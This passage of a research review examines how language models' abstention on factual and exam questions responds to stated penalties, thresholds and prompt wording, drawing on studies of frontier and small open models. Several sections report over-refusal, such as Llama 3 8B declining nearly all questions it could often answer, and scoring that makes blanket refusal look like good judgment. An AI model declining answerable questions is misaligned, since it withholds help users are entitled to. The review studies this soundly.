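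Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on the finding that stating the rule raised scores when errors were heavily penalized. It did so in 34 of 36 comparisons, across six models, three question sets and two ratios. But the prompt without the rule also gave the model no way to decline, so the comparison mixes the effect of the numbers with the effect of being allowed to decline. Only the rates in the table isolate the effect of the numbers, because they all come from prompts that permitted refusal.

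### Four frontier models on short factual questions

The best evidence that models do abstain more as the penalty rises comes from the case study by Kalai and colleagues, which used newer models and a prompt that left them less to work out. They tested four leading models of late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. These are short questions about obscure facts, such as the years in which a particular Mexican politician was vice president, and the model has to answer without options to choose from.

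Each question came with a scoring rule that set a threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. At the three higher thresholds, the model was supposed to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, and its score for abstaining would equal the threshold. At zero, it was supposed to never abstain. Another model, GPT-4.1, sorted the replies into correct, wrong and unanswered. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose.

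The published scores allow an estimate of how strongly the models responded. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right, and its replies score 0.05 at a penalty of 1. That score is the share right minus the share wrong, so 44% were wrong and 7% were abstentions. When told never to abstain, GPT-5 got 50% right, which would score 0 at the same penalty. When the prompt stated t = 0.5, it scored 0.18. Replacing an answer with an abstention adds at most one point to the total, so GPT-5 must have abstained on at least 18% of the questions, provided that permission to abstain didn't help it get more of them right.

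| Model | Abstention with no rule stated | Accuracy when told never to abstain | Score at L = 1 if it answered everything | Actual score at L = 1 | Abstention at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 71% | 0.42 | 0.46 | at least 4% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.18 | at least 18% |
| Grok 4 | 4% | 49% | −0.02 | 0.22 | at least 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 46% | −0.08 | 0.14 | at least 22% |

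Because Kalai and colleagues round their scores to two decimals, the calculated percentages could be off by a point or two, but the increases for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are much too large for rounding to explain. Between a prompt with no scoring rule and one with a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5's abstention rate at least doubled and Grok 4's rose from about 4% to 24% or more. Claude Opus 4.5 already declined a third of the questions with no scoring rule, so a threshold of 0.5 could even have been a reason for it to answer more.

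Part of the slope comes from the instruction at t = 0 never to abstain, which a model can obey without weighing any probabilities. Such an instruction can have a large effect. Kalai and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions with no stated rule and on 1.5% when told to make its best guess. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions and its errors from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so GPT-5-mini had been declining questions it was very unlikely to get right. The steps from 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.9 are a stricter test of whether a model uses the number, because the prompt allows abstention at all three and only the number changes.

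### Why a negative score means too little accuracy

At the two highest thresholds, all four models scored below zero on the penalty scale. They had become more cautious, but they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The sign of the score depends on one comparison. Let A be the share of a model's answers that are correct, counting only the questions it answers. Each answer then earns A − (1 − A)L points on average. Substituting L = t/(1 − t) and multiplying by coverage gives the score per question:

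score = coverage × (A − t)/(1 − t).

Coverage and 1 − t are both positive, so the score is negative exactly when A is below t. All four models therefore got less than 75% of their answers right at a threshold of 0.75, and less than 90% at 0.9.

Gemini 3 Pro responded to the higher penalties, but not enough. It scored −0.05 at t = 0.75 and −1.50 at t = 0.9. If it had answered everything with its usual accuracy of 71%, it would have scored −0.16 and −1.90, so its extra caution saved points. On the scale the prompt described, where abstaining earns t, it averaged about 0.74 points per question at t = 0.75, just below the 0.75 it would have earned by always abstaining. At t = 0.9 it averaged 0.75, compared with 0.90 for always abstaining.

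The score of −1.50 at t = 0.9 also limits how accurate the model can have been and how many questions it can have answered. Putting the score into the formula gives coverage × (0.9 − A) = 0.15. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, A, the accuracy on answered questions, can't exceed 75%. If declining some questions left A no lower than the usual 71%, the model must have answered at least 79% of all the questions. If it got no more than 71% of all the questions right, it can't have answered more than about 96% of them.

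The two ends of that range correspond to different faults. A model that answered 79% of the questions would have abstained at about the minimum rate the rule requires for this accuracy, since the rule allows it to answer at most 0.71/0.9, or about 79%. But it would have chosen which questions to decline no better than at random. A model that answered 96% would have declined questions it usually got wrong, but far too few of them. The published score is consistent with either case, or anything in between. For the other three models, which are less accurate, the minimum abstention rate at t = 0.9 is between 44% and 49%.

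Kalai and colleagues call the negative scores a sign of strong overconfidence, but models could also score below zero because they choose to answer even when their confidence is too low. The researchers didn't collect the models' stated confidence, which would distinguish the two explanations.

A second result from the case study shows that the models could have made better decisions. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. At L = 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55, Grok 4's from 0.22 to 0.26 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.17. It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. Disagreement between two attempts is a sign of uncertainty, which the models hadn't fully taken into account when they decided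 without this check. Some of their loss at high thresholds therefore comes from poor use of the uncertainty they had, not only from missing knowledge.

### GPT-4o at a threshold of 10%

Models can also abstain too often. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) told models what confidence threshold to use and varied it. According to Moon's summary, large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but their decisions departed from it. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions.

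At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o should have declined only the questions on which its best answer had less than a one-in-ten chance of being right. No four-option question meets that condition, because even a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The offset would then be the whole 47 points. An offset this large at a low threshold also limits the slope, because an abstention rate that starts at 47% can rise by at most 53 points as the threshold increases.

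The comparison with the GPQA results is evidence against treating the offset as a fixed trait of a model. At a ratio of 8 to −1, which implies nearly the same threshold, Wu and colleagues saw GPT-4o abstain on 3% of the questions. The two experiments used different questions, and one stated a threshold while the other stated points. Some mixture of these differences changed GPT-4o's abstention rate by 44 percentage points, more than the full range of penalties changed any model's rate on GPQA. A user who measured GPT-4o's offset in one of these settings and tried to correct for it in the other would increase the error.

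### Why some curves slope and others are flat

The most obvious possible explanation for the differing results is that only some prompts stated an explicit threshold. Kalai and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues told the model how confident it should be before answering, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues gave only the points for right and wrong answers and found little change in abstention.

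But Wu and colleagues also gave only points, without an explicit threshold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate still rose from 2% to 42%. So a model can respond to some degree without being told the threshold. Stating the threshold doesn't guarantee a response, either. Moon gave four small open models the same rule Kalai and colleagues used, including the explicit threshold, on 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA. These models also scored lower than they would have by always abstaining at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, but none abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. With 200 questions, Moon could have missed a rise of a few percentage points, but not a steep one.

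This is the cleanest comparison available, because the wording and questions are nearly the same and only the models differ. It favors the explanation that strong models respond to the penalty and weak ones don't. But "strong" covers several things. The four commercial models are larger and reason at length before replying, and their developers may have trained them specifically to admit ignorance.

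Accuracy alone doesn't account for the differences between models. On GPQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 57% and 55%, and they saw the same questions with the same prompt. Yet Claude's abstention rate rose by 40 percentage points across the six rules, while Gemini's rose by 4. Differences in how their developers trained them seem a more likely cause, but the experiment can't identify which differences matter.

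Question type probably matters as well. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions without being told about any penalty, but it almost always answered the exam-style questions in RiskEval. A question about an obscure date may lead a model to check whether it can recall the fact, while a physics problem with four options leads it to work through the problem until it has an answer. This would explain why models almost never abstained on MedQA in either study that used it. It remains a guess, because the prompts differed as well as the questions.

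The prompt can affect the result even when the questions stay the same. On GPQA, Mohamadi and colleagues saw GPT-4o's abstention rate rise by 16 percentage points between a prompt with no points and a penalty of 100, while in the table above it rose by 6 percentage points across all six rules. They concluded that models ignore the penalty, yet they found a larger response from GPT-4o than the study behind the table, whose conclusion was that models adapt to it.

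In a small side test in their case study, Kalai and colleagues replaced the reward for abstaining with a penalty for errors and got similar performance, so the slope doesn't seem to depend on which of the two the prompt describes. But their sample penalty wording also tells the model when to abstain ("hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct"), so the test can't show what these models would do if given only the points. None of these studies tested the same frontier model on both SimpleQA and GPQA, with and without an explicit threshold, which would be needed to separate the effect of the threshold from that of question type.

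## The view that the offer of abstention matters and the size of the penalty does not

A prompt that states a numerical penalty for wrong answers usually also invites the model to abstain, so a model that responds only to the invitation can appear to respond to the penalty. On this third view of the evidence, the wording of a prompt switches a model between answering most questions and abstaining on most of them, and the size of the penalty makes little difference.

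Testing this view requires varying the wording and the threshold separately. Moon did so in November 2026 and found that the wording had a very large effect and the threshold almost none.

### One added sentence at three thresholds

Moon tested four small open models, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers publish intermediate versions as well as the final ones. The main study used three versions of each: one trained on example replies, one then also trained on comparisons between better and worse replies, and the released model. All 12 answered the same 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and half from PopQA, which asks about subjects ranging from famous to obscure.

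Each question came with Kalai and colleagues' rule, which states the threshold and gives an abstention a score equal to it. Moon ran every prompt with and without the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." This line doesn't change which questions are worth answering, because the rule already allows abstention and sets its score. Moon also ran both versions without any rule.

The table gives abstention rates in percent. The first four rows are the released models, and the last four are other open models that help address an objection discussed below.

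| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.75 | Line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Mean of the 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
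| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 30 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 6 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 32 | 39 | 41 | 39 |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the abstention line raised the mean abstention rate for the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the mean by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Yet the models' own estimates, after Moon converted them to realistic probabilities, implied that the rate should have risen by about 42 points.

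The drop in abstention without the line is harder to justify than no change, because a model with fixed beliefs can't abstain less as the threshold rises. The drop was too large and consistent to be chance (95% interval from −6.3 to −4.7 points), and there were many reversals on individual questions. OLMo 3 had the largest drop of the four released models, from 80% to 68%.

Stating any rule did raise mean abstention, from 4% to around 20% without the line and from 54% to more than 90% with it. The increase was just as large at t = 0.5 as at t = 0.9, so a tester who compared only a prompt without a rule and a prompt with t = 0.9 could easily mistake the effect of stating a rule for an effect of the threshold.

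Part of the line's effect is on how models phrase their replies. Without it, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 almost never declared an abstention in their first sentence, and the grading model inferred nearly all of their abstentions from longer replies that never committed to an answer. With the line, nearly all abstentions were explicit. Counting only declared abstentions would therefore make the line's effect larger, from about 14% to 91%.

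### The same threshold in other words

The abstention line names a reply and limits the model to a short one, so either feature could be responsible. Moon tried several other wordings on the same 500 questions. All but one state a threshold of 0.75.

| Wording | Mean abstention |
|---|---|
| A request to keep the reply to a few words, plus the rule | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
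| The rule alone | 20% |
| Answer only if more than 75% confident; a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" if below 75%; that reply earns 0.75, a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0 | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know the answer (no threshold) | 55% |
| The rule plus the abstention line | 91% |

Asking for brevity lowered abstention, so short replies can't explain the effect of the line. Supplying the words for an abstention seems to matter more. The four prompts that did so produced the four highest abstention rates, though they differ in other ways too. Simply permitting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold or points, produced more abstention than five prompts that required 75% confidence.

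A single model can vary far more than these averages. At t = 0.75, the released OLMo 3 answered 96.8% of the questions when the prompt also asked for a few words, and 2.4% when it offered "I don't know" for 0.75 points. When Moon gave OLMo 3 only the points, with no stated threshold, the share it answered rose slightly with the penalty, from 40.4% at a penalty of 1 to 42.2% at 3 and 45.6% at 4. A user who wanted more caution would have done better to reword the prompt than to raise the penalty.

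In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions that always included an option for "I don't know" or "none of the above". They then added an "abstain clause" that warned of the consequences of a wrong answer, or an "extreme abstain clause" that put more pressure on the model. On questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate rose from 20% with no clause to 34% with the ordinary clause and about 46% with the extreme one. Mixtral 8x22B's rate rose from 20% to 53% with the ordinary clause but was only about 43% with the extreme one. GPT-3.5 Turbo also abstained less with the extreme clause than with the ordinary one. Neither clause stated a penalty, so the study didn't test whether the size of a penalty matters, but it shows that a stronger warning doesn't reliably make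 models abstain more.

### Whether abstention had room to rise

With the abstention line, the 12 versions already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5, so abstention could rise by at most 7 percentage points. This limit might hide a model's response to the threshold.

This explanation doesn't work for the prompts without the line, where abstention started at 24% and had room to rise, or for the four models at the bottom of the first table. With the line, those models' abstention rates stayed between 38% and 66%. As t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-14B's rate increased the most, by 3.4 points, or 17 questions out of 500. Phi-4's rate rose by 2.6 points, and the rates of the other two fell by 0.4 points.

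Qwen2.5-7B responded the most to the threshold of the small models. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, its abstention rate rose from 53% to 59% without the line and by 4.8 points with it. So the threshold had some effect on at least one small model, but adding the line at t = 0.75 raised the same model's rate by 35 points.

The view is less convincing for the strongest models. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested received the same rule without the abstention line, and they abstained more as the threshold rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also abstained more on GPQA as the scoring became harsher, although every prompt offered the same way to decline. Moon's study includes no frontier models, so it doesn't show how much the line would change their behavior.

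### Rewards for abstaining

Evidence from small commercial models points in a similar direction. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on 14,267 PopQA questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost either 0 or 1 point, and most prompts also offered a reward for replying "I don't know". The models had to state their confidence in any answer they gave.

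If abstaining earns a points, answering pays when p − (1 − p)L > a, which puts the threshold at

t = (L + a)/(1 + L).

The table shows the abstention rates and the thresholds that this formula gives. The prompt for the first row allowed "I don't know" without giving a score for it, so the thresholds in that row are calculated with a score of zero for that answer.

| Reward for abstaining | t with no penalty | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini | t with a penalty of 1 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
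|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0 | 12% | 30% | 0.5 | 15% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 23% | 39% | 0.6 | 31% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 24% | 35% | 0.7 | 31% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 27% | 37% | 0.8 | 32% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 26% | 39% | 0.9 | 35% | 39% |

With a penalty of 1, offering GPT-5 mini 0.2 points for abstaining raised its abstention rate from 15% to 31%, although the confidence threshold for answering rose only from 0.5 to 0.6. Increasing the reward to 0.8 raised the threshold to 0.9 but the abstention rate by only 4 percentage points. Once the prompt offered a reward, GPT-4o mini's abstention rate barely changed with the reward's size.

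GPT-5 mini also abstained on 23% of questions at a threshold of 0.2, with a reward on offer, but on 15% at a threshold of 0.5, without one. A model comparing its confidence with the threshold would have abstained more at 0.5.

Zong and colleagues also tried extreme values with GPT-5 mini. Starting from a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, they raised the penalty to 100, which moves the threshold from 0.7 to 0.99. Their published error rates imply that abstention stayed at about 31%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40, abstention rose to about 57%. A large enough reward therefore does have some effect. But a correct answer earned only 1 point, so the model should have abstained on every question.

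All of these prompts also instructed the model to say "I don't know" if it "truly" didn't know, which may explain some of this. That criterion doesn't depend on the points, so a model that took it literally would have little reason to abstain more as the penalty rose. The experiment therefore shows that the points had little influence alongside that instruction, and they might have had more without it.

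Changes to the rest of the prompt had larger effects. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, adding five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, raised GPT-5 mini's abstention rate from 31% to 44%. Removing the request for a confidence score from that longer prompt raised the rate to 75%. Neither change affected the points, so the threshold was 0.7 throughout.

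### When the correct option is missing

In the multiple-choice experiment where they removed the correct option, Kim and Jung also compared three instructions about abstaining. In the first, they pointed out that the scoring rule allowed abstention and asked the model to maximize its expected score. In the second, they told it to abstain if unsure, and in the third, to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The penalty stayed at 1 point in all three.

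On questions it could reliably answer in their original form, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 31% of the time with the instruction about scores, 33% with the one about being unsure, and 9% with the one about missing answers. Across the six models, replacing the instruction about scores with the one about missing answers lowered the rate of wrong choices by 8 to 30 percentage points. Changing the penalty had almost no effect, but the penalties tested varied too little to warrant much change in the models' choices.

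All three prompts offered abstention, so the offer can't explain the difference between them. The instruction about missing answers gave the model a useful hint about what might be wrong with the question, which may lead a model to check each option instead of picking the closest one. Inviting the model to abstain when unsure was much less effective, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse, with wrong choices rising from 41% to 48%. The experiment is good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence that the offer of abstention does. Because no question had a correct option, the experiment couldn't test whether an instruction also made models refuse questions they should answer.

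### An extra option on true-or-false questions

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested the effect of offering models the option to abstain without a scoring rule. They added "Unknown" as a third option to 1,000 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every problem had a definite answer. Three commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On the harder of the two problem sets, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" 69% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 62% to 23%.

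The option's label hardly mattered. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". When Ling and colleagues removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. Guessing would get 50% right, so if the models either knew each answer or guessed blindly, they knew about a third of them.

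Ling and colleagues conclude that much of this abstention reflects the prompt rather than real uncertainty. But the models did decline the problems they were worse at. Without the extra option, they got about 79% of all the problems right, which implies about 86% on the ones they didn't decline. When a model has a 66% chance of being right, whether it should decline depends on the penalty. Answering would gain 0.32 points on average at a penalty of 1 and lose 0.36 at a penalty of 3. The prompt stated no penalty, so it gave the models no basis for choosing between answering and declining in such cases.

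It is also doubtful that choosing "Unknown" here was abstention. In logic, "Unknown" is a valid answer meaning that the premises don't settle the matter, and both problem sets originally used it as a third label. When asked why they had chosen it, the models attributed the choice to the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. They may have made a logical error that offering only "true" and "false" had prevented. The random words don't rule this out, because a third option next to "true" and "false" naturally suggests "neither".

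Four-option exam questions avoid this ambiguity, and the extra option had almost no effect on them. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and the highest abstention rate was 7.4%. On MedQA, the medical exam questions that models in earlier studies almost never declined, the three models chose "Unknown" between 0.6% and 2.5% of the time. Offering abstention therefore has its largest effects on questions that ask a model to recall a fact, and very little effect on exam questions with a list of plausible answers.

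### Correct answers lost to blanket refusal

Zong and colleagues asked the model for a best guess after every "I don't know", so they could count how many of the declined questions it would have got right. For this comparison, they used a short prompt to tell the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, and they didn't mention points or confidence.

| Model | Abstention rate | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers kept |
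|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.6% | 47.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.6% |

With a prompt that allowed it to say "I don't know", Llama 3 8B answered roughly 30 of the 14,267 questions. It had answered about 4,400 correctly with a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. The full prompt, with points, a confidence score and the five principles, brought its coverage back to 45%, so its reluctance to answer did not persist. The full prompt gave the same permission to abstain and more reasons for caution, yet the model refused far less often.

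GPT-5 mini gave up more than half of its correct answers by abstaining, but this can still raise its score when wrong answers are penalized. At a penalty of 1, its replies to the short prompt would average about 0.16 points per question, compared with −0.06 when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. With no penalty, the same abstentions would halve its score, from about 0.45 to 0.23.

A score can therefore make blanket refusal look like good judgment. In Moon's tests at t = 0.75, where always abstaining earns 0.75 on the reward scale, the released OLMo 2 7B scored 0.55 without the abstention line and 0.756 with it. (The second figure comes from half as many questions.) With the line, the model declined 94% of the questions and scored almost exactly the same as always abstaining. The line lowered the score of the more accurate 32B version from 0.833 to 0.752 on the same questions, or from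 about 166 points to 4 over 500 questions on the penalty scale.

The 12 small versions could have scored much higher with a better policy for abstaining. When Moon told them never to abstain, they got an average of about 237 of the 500 questions right. With the abstention line and t = 0.5, they answered about 37 on average and got about 31 right, for a score of 25 points at a penalty of 1. They chose well which questions to answer, but gave up more than 200 correct answers. A separate program applying the threshold to the models' converted estimates would have given about 161 correct answers and 69 wrong ones, for a score of 92.

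That comparison somewhat favors the program, because Moon converted the estimates using other questions from the same sets. With a conversion based only on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, the program answered too often and lost its advantage. With the two sets swapped, it kept a clear advantage at t = 0.5.

At t = 0.75 the program's lead in the main comparison shrank to about 8 points over 500 questions, too little to distinguish from chance. Few answers were likely enough to be right at that threshold, so refusing nearly everything lost few points. At t = 0.9 the models answered too often. They answered about 8% of the questions, twice as many as the program, and scored below zero. With the line in place, the models refused nearly the same share of questions at every threshold, which was far too many at a penalty of 1 and slightly too few at a penalty of 9.

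## Whether a steady overall rate hides reversals on single questions

A model that declines the same share of questions at every threshold may decline different questions each time. Suppose a model faces ten questions, A to J, at two thresholds.

| Questions | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | Possible with fixed beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Declines | Answers | No |
| E, F, G, H | Answers | Declines | Yes |
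| I, J | Answers | Answers | Yes |

The abstention rate is 40% at both thresholds, but the model reverses its decision about whether to abstain on questions A, B, C and D, which a model with fixed beliefs can't do.

The change in the abstention rate equals the share of questions the model newly declines minus the share it reverses, meaning those it had declined but now answers. In the example both shares are 40%, so the rate stays flat even though the model changes 80% of its decisions. The rate would also stay flat if the model changed none of them. A rising rate can hide reversals too. If a model newly declines 30% of the questions and reverses 20%, the rate rises by 10 points. When the rate falls, the size of the drop is the minimum share of reversals. OLMo 3 7B's abstention rate fell from 80% to 68% between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, so it must have reversed at least 12% of the questions.

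### How often small open models reverse

Moon looked for reversals by giving the 12 versions of small open models the same 1,000 questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A question counted as a reversal if the model declined it at any threshold and answered it at a higher one. Between 1.4% and 40.1% of a version's questions were reversals, with a mean of 13.5%. The three versions of OLMo 3 raised that mean a lot, at 30.2%, 36.8% and 40.1%, while the other nine averaged about 6%.

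With the abstention line, only 0.2% to 7.6% of questions failed, but the two results aren't directly comparable. With the line, Moon used three thresholds instead of five, which leaves fewer chances to fail. A model that tossed a coin at each threshold would fail on 81% of questions with five thresholds and on 50% with three. OLMo 3 also had little opportunity to reverse, because with the line it answered only 2% to 3% of the questions at each threshold.

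Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 are more informative. With the line, both models declined largely the same questions whatever the threshold. Tulu 3 declined 76% to 82% of the questions. If it had picked them at random each time, about 36% of questions would have failed the test, but only 6.2% did. For SmolLM3, about 12% would have failed with random picking, but only 0.2% did.

### Decoding noise

Moon's main run used greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs the most probable next word, so random word choice can't directly explain the reversals. But if a model is nearly evenly split between answering and declining, a small change in the prompt, such as "90%" instead of "75%", could switch its decision in either direction.

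To see how common such close calls were, Moon drew five replies to each of 100 questions at t = 0.75 and a temperature of 1, where the model picks words at random according to their probabilities. OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions. Its overall abstention rate was 66%, close to the 69% under greedy decoding.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how many reversals randomness alone could produce. Suppose the threshold had no effect, so that the replies at five thresholds were five random draws. OLMo 3 would then abstain at some thresholds and answer at others on 55% of the questions. If one or four of the five decisions are abstentions, only one of the five possible orders avoids a reversal. If two or three are abstentions, only one of the ten possible orders does. Between 80% and 90% of these mixed questions would therefore contain a reversal,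 or 44% to 50% of all questions.

| Released model | Same decision in all five samples | Failures expected from random draws alone | Failures found with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 45% | 44–50% | 40.1% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67% | 26–30% | 7.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 79% | 17–19% | 8.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% | 14–16% | 2.5% |

Sampling one random reply per threshold could therefore have produced more reversals than Moon found, even if the threshold had no effect on the models. Greedy decoding removes much of this noise, but probably not all of its effect on OLMo 3, whose greedy decision differed from the majority of its own five samples on 18% of the questions. Many of OLMo 3's reversals may come from questions where it was almost equally likely to answer or abstain, rather than from a consistent tendency to answer when the penalty is higher.

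This is only a partial explanation. A model that assigns a 75% probability to its answer being correct faces a close call at t = 0.75, but it should clearly answer at 0.5 and decline at 0.99. If the decision is a close call at all five thresholds, the threshold has very little influence on that decision.

Larger models also change single decisions while their totals stay steady. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents abstain when they should, repeated 526 tasks three times without changing anything. GPT-5.5's results on abstaining differed between runs on 16.2% of tasks, and Kimi K2.5's on 37.3%, although overall scores moved by only about 3 points. Kimi K2.5 ran at temperature 0, which should remove random word choice. However, an agent's task takes many steps, so small differences have more chance to grow than in a reply to a trivia question.

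Some abstentions are much more stable. Ling and colleagues reran the logic problems on which an "Unknown" option had led models to abstain. The models abstained in all three repeats on 66.1% of those problems, compared with the 8.2% expected from independent draws at the average rate. Abstention therefore depends heavily on the problem, but the models answered at least once on the remaining third.

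### Beliefs that change with the threshold

A stated threshold might also change a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. The change needed to explain a reversal depends on the thresholds. If a model declines at 0.5 but answers at 0.9, its estimate has to rise by at least 40 percentage points, whereas a rise of 4 points can be enough if it declines at 0.95 but answers at 0.99. Moon's totals combine both kinds of reversal, so they don't show how many would require an implausibly large change.

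Wang and colleagues found that average confidence stayed steady as the penalty rose, which is evidence against a general shift in belief. Average accuracy also barely changed. But these averages, too, can hide changes on single questions.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured GPT-4o's confidence on single questions from the probabilities the model gave to four answer options, first without a threshold in the prompt and then with one. Confidence measured without the threshold had a correlation of −0.69 with abstention, and the threshold had one of 0.63, so both helped predict the decision. When confidence was measured with the threshold in the prompt, the threshold had already changed the probabilities, and the correlations were −0.91 for confidence and 0.11 for the threshold.

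But raising the threshold by 20 points increased the probability GPT-4o gave to the abstention option by about 7 points on average. That change is mostly in the wrong direction to explain reversals, in which a model becomes more inclined to answer as the threshold rises.

### Answers that change between prompts

A model's chance of being right depends on which answer it would give. If its candidate answer is one date at t = 0.5 and a different date at t = 0.9, it could reasonably abstain at 0.5 and answer at 0.9.

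Moon checked for this by comparing the wording of replies, which doesn't work well for models that give long replies. None of OLMo 3's replies at t = 0.75 exactly matched its reply when told never to abstain, but this comparison also counts a rephrased reply with the same answer as a mismatch. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. In the GPT-4o experiment, the model's first choice was still its most probable answer in 81.6% of the trials with a threshold, so its preferred answer changed in nearly one in five.

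Answers change most on the questions that models decline. When the same experiment let models abstain without stating a threshold, DeepSeek kept the same top answer on 92% of the questions it answered, but on only 67% of those it declined. For Qwen 80B, the figures were 90% and 77%. Still, a new answer can justify a reversal between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 only if the model's confidence in it is at least 90%, and a model that switches between answers is probably not that confident in any of them.

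Other question-level results can also depend on whether models change their answers. Moon found that models declined more correct answers than they would have if they had declined the ones they rated least likely to be right. The excess averaged about 7 per 100 abstentions. It fell to about 1 when Moon used only questions on which the answer stayed the same, and rose to about 15 when Moon judged each reply by the answer it contained.

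### How scoring changes the curve

A reply such as "sources differ, and it may have been either of two people" neither answers the question nor says "I don't know". Moon's grading model counts it as an abstention. Moon also tried a simpler rule, which counts a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "abstain".

The two methods often disagreed. Of OLMo 3's 1,000 replies at t = 0.75, both counted 559 as abstentions and 234 as answers. The grader alone counted another 143 as abstentions, and the keyword rule alone counted 64, which would happen if a reply opened with "I'm not sure" and then gave an answer. This difference in counting is the main reason OLMo 3 scored −0.23 points per question with the grader but −0.54 with the keyword rule.

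The choice between the grader and the keyword rule also affects which models appear inconsistent. With the keyword rule, the share of questions with a reversal rose to between 32.2% and 53.7% for the three OLMo 3 versions but was at most 2.3% for the other nine models. Tulu 3's share was about 8% with the grader and fell to nearly zero with the keyword rule, because the model was mostly switching between definite and vague answers, not between answering and openly declining.

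Moon and a separate Claude model labeled 300 replies without knowing which model had written them, then settled the few disagreements. On a random sample of 240, the grader matched the final labels 97.1% of the time and the keyword rule 83.8%. Even the grader's few errors matter in a test for reversals, because a single misread reply can create a false one. If a grader misjudged whether a model had abstained in 2% of replies, and the errors were independent, about 8% of questions where the model's decision never changed would fail a five-threshold test. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 failed at about that rate, so grading errors could account for many of their reversals. OLMo 3 failed on 40% of questions, which is too many for grading errors to plausibly explain.

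Unfinished replies cause a similar problem. Moon limited most replies to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which cut off 11.2% of OLMo 3's replies at t = 0.75. OLMo 3's score would be −0.14 if all of those replies counted as abstentions and −0.48 if they all counted as wrong. An early version of SmolLM3 reached the limit on 99% of its replies. It scored 0.16, better than never answering, because the grader treated many unfinished replies as abstentions.

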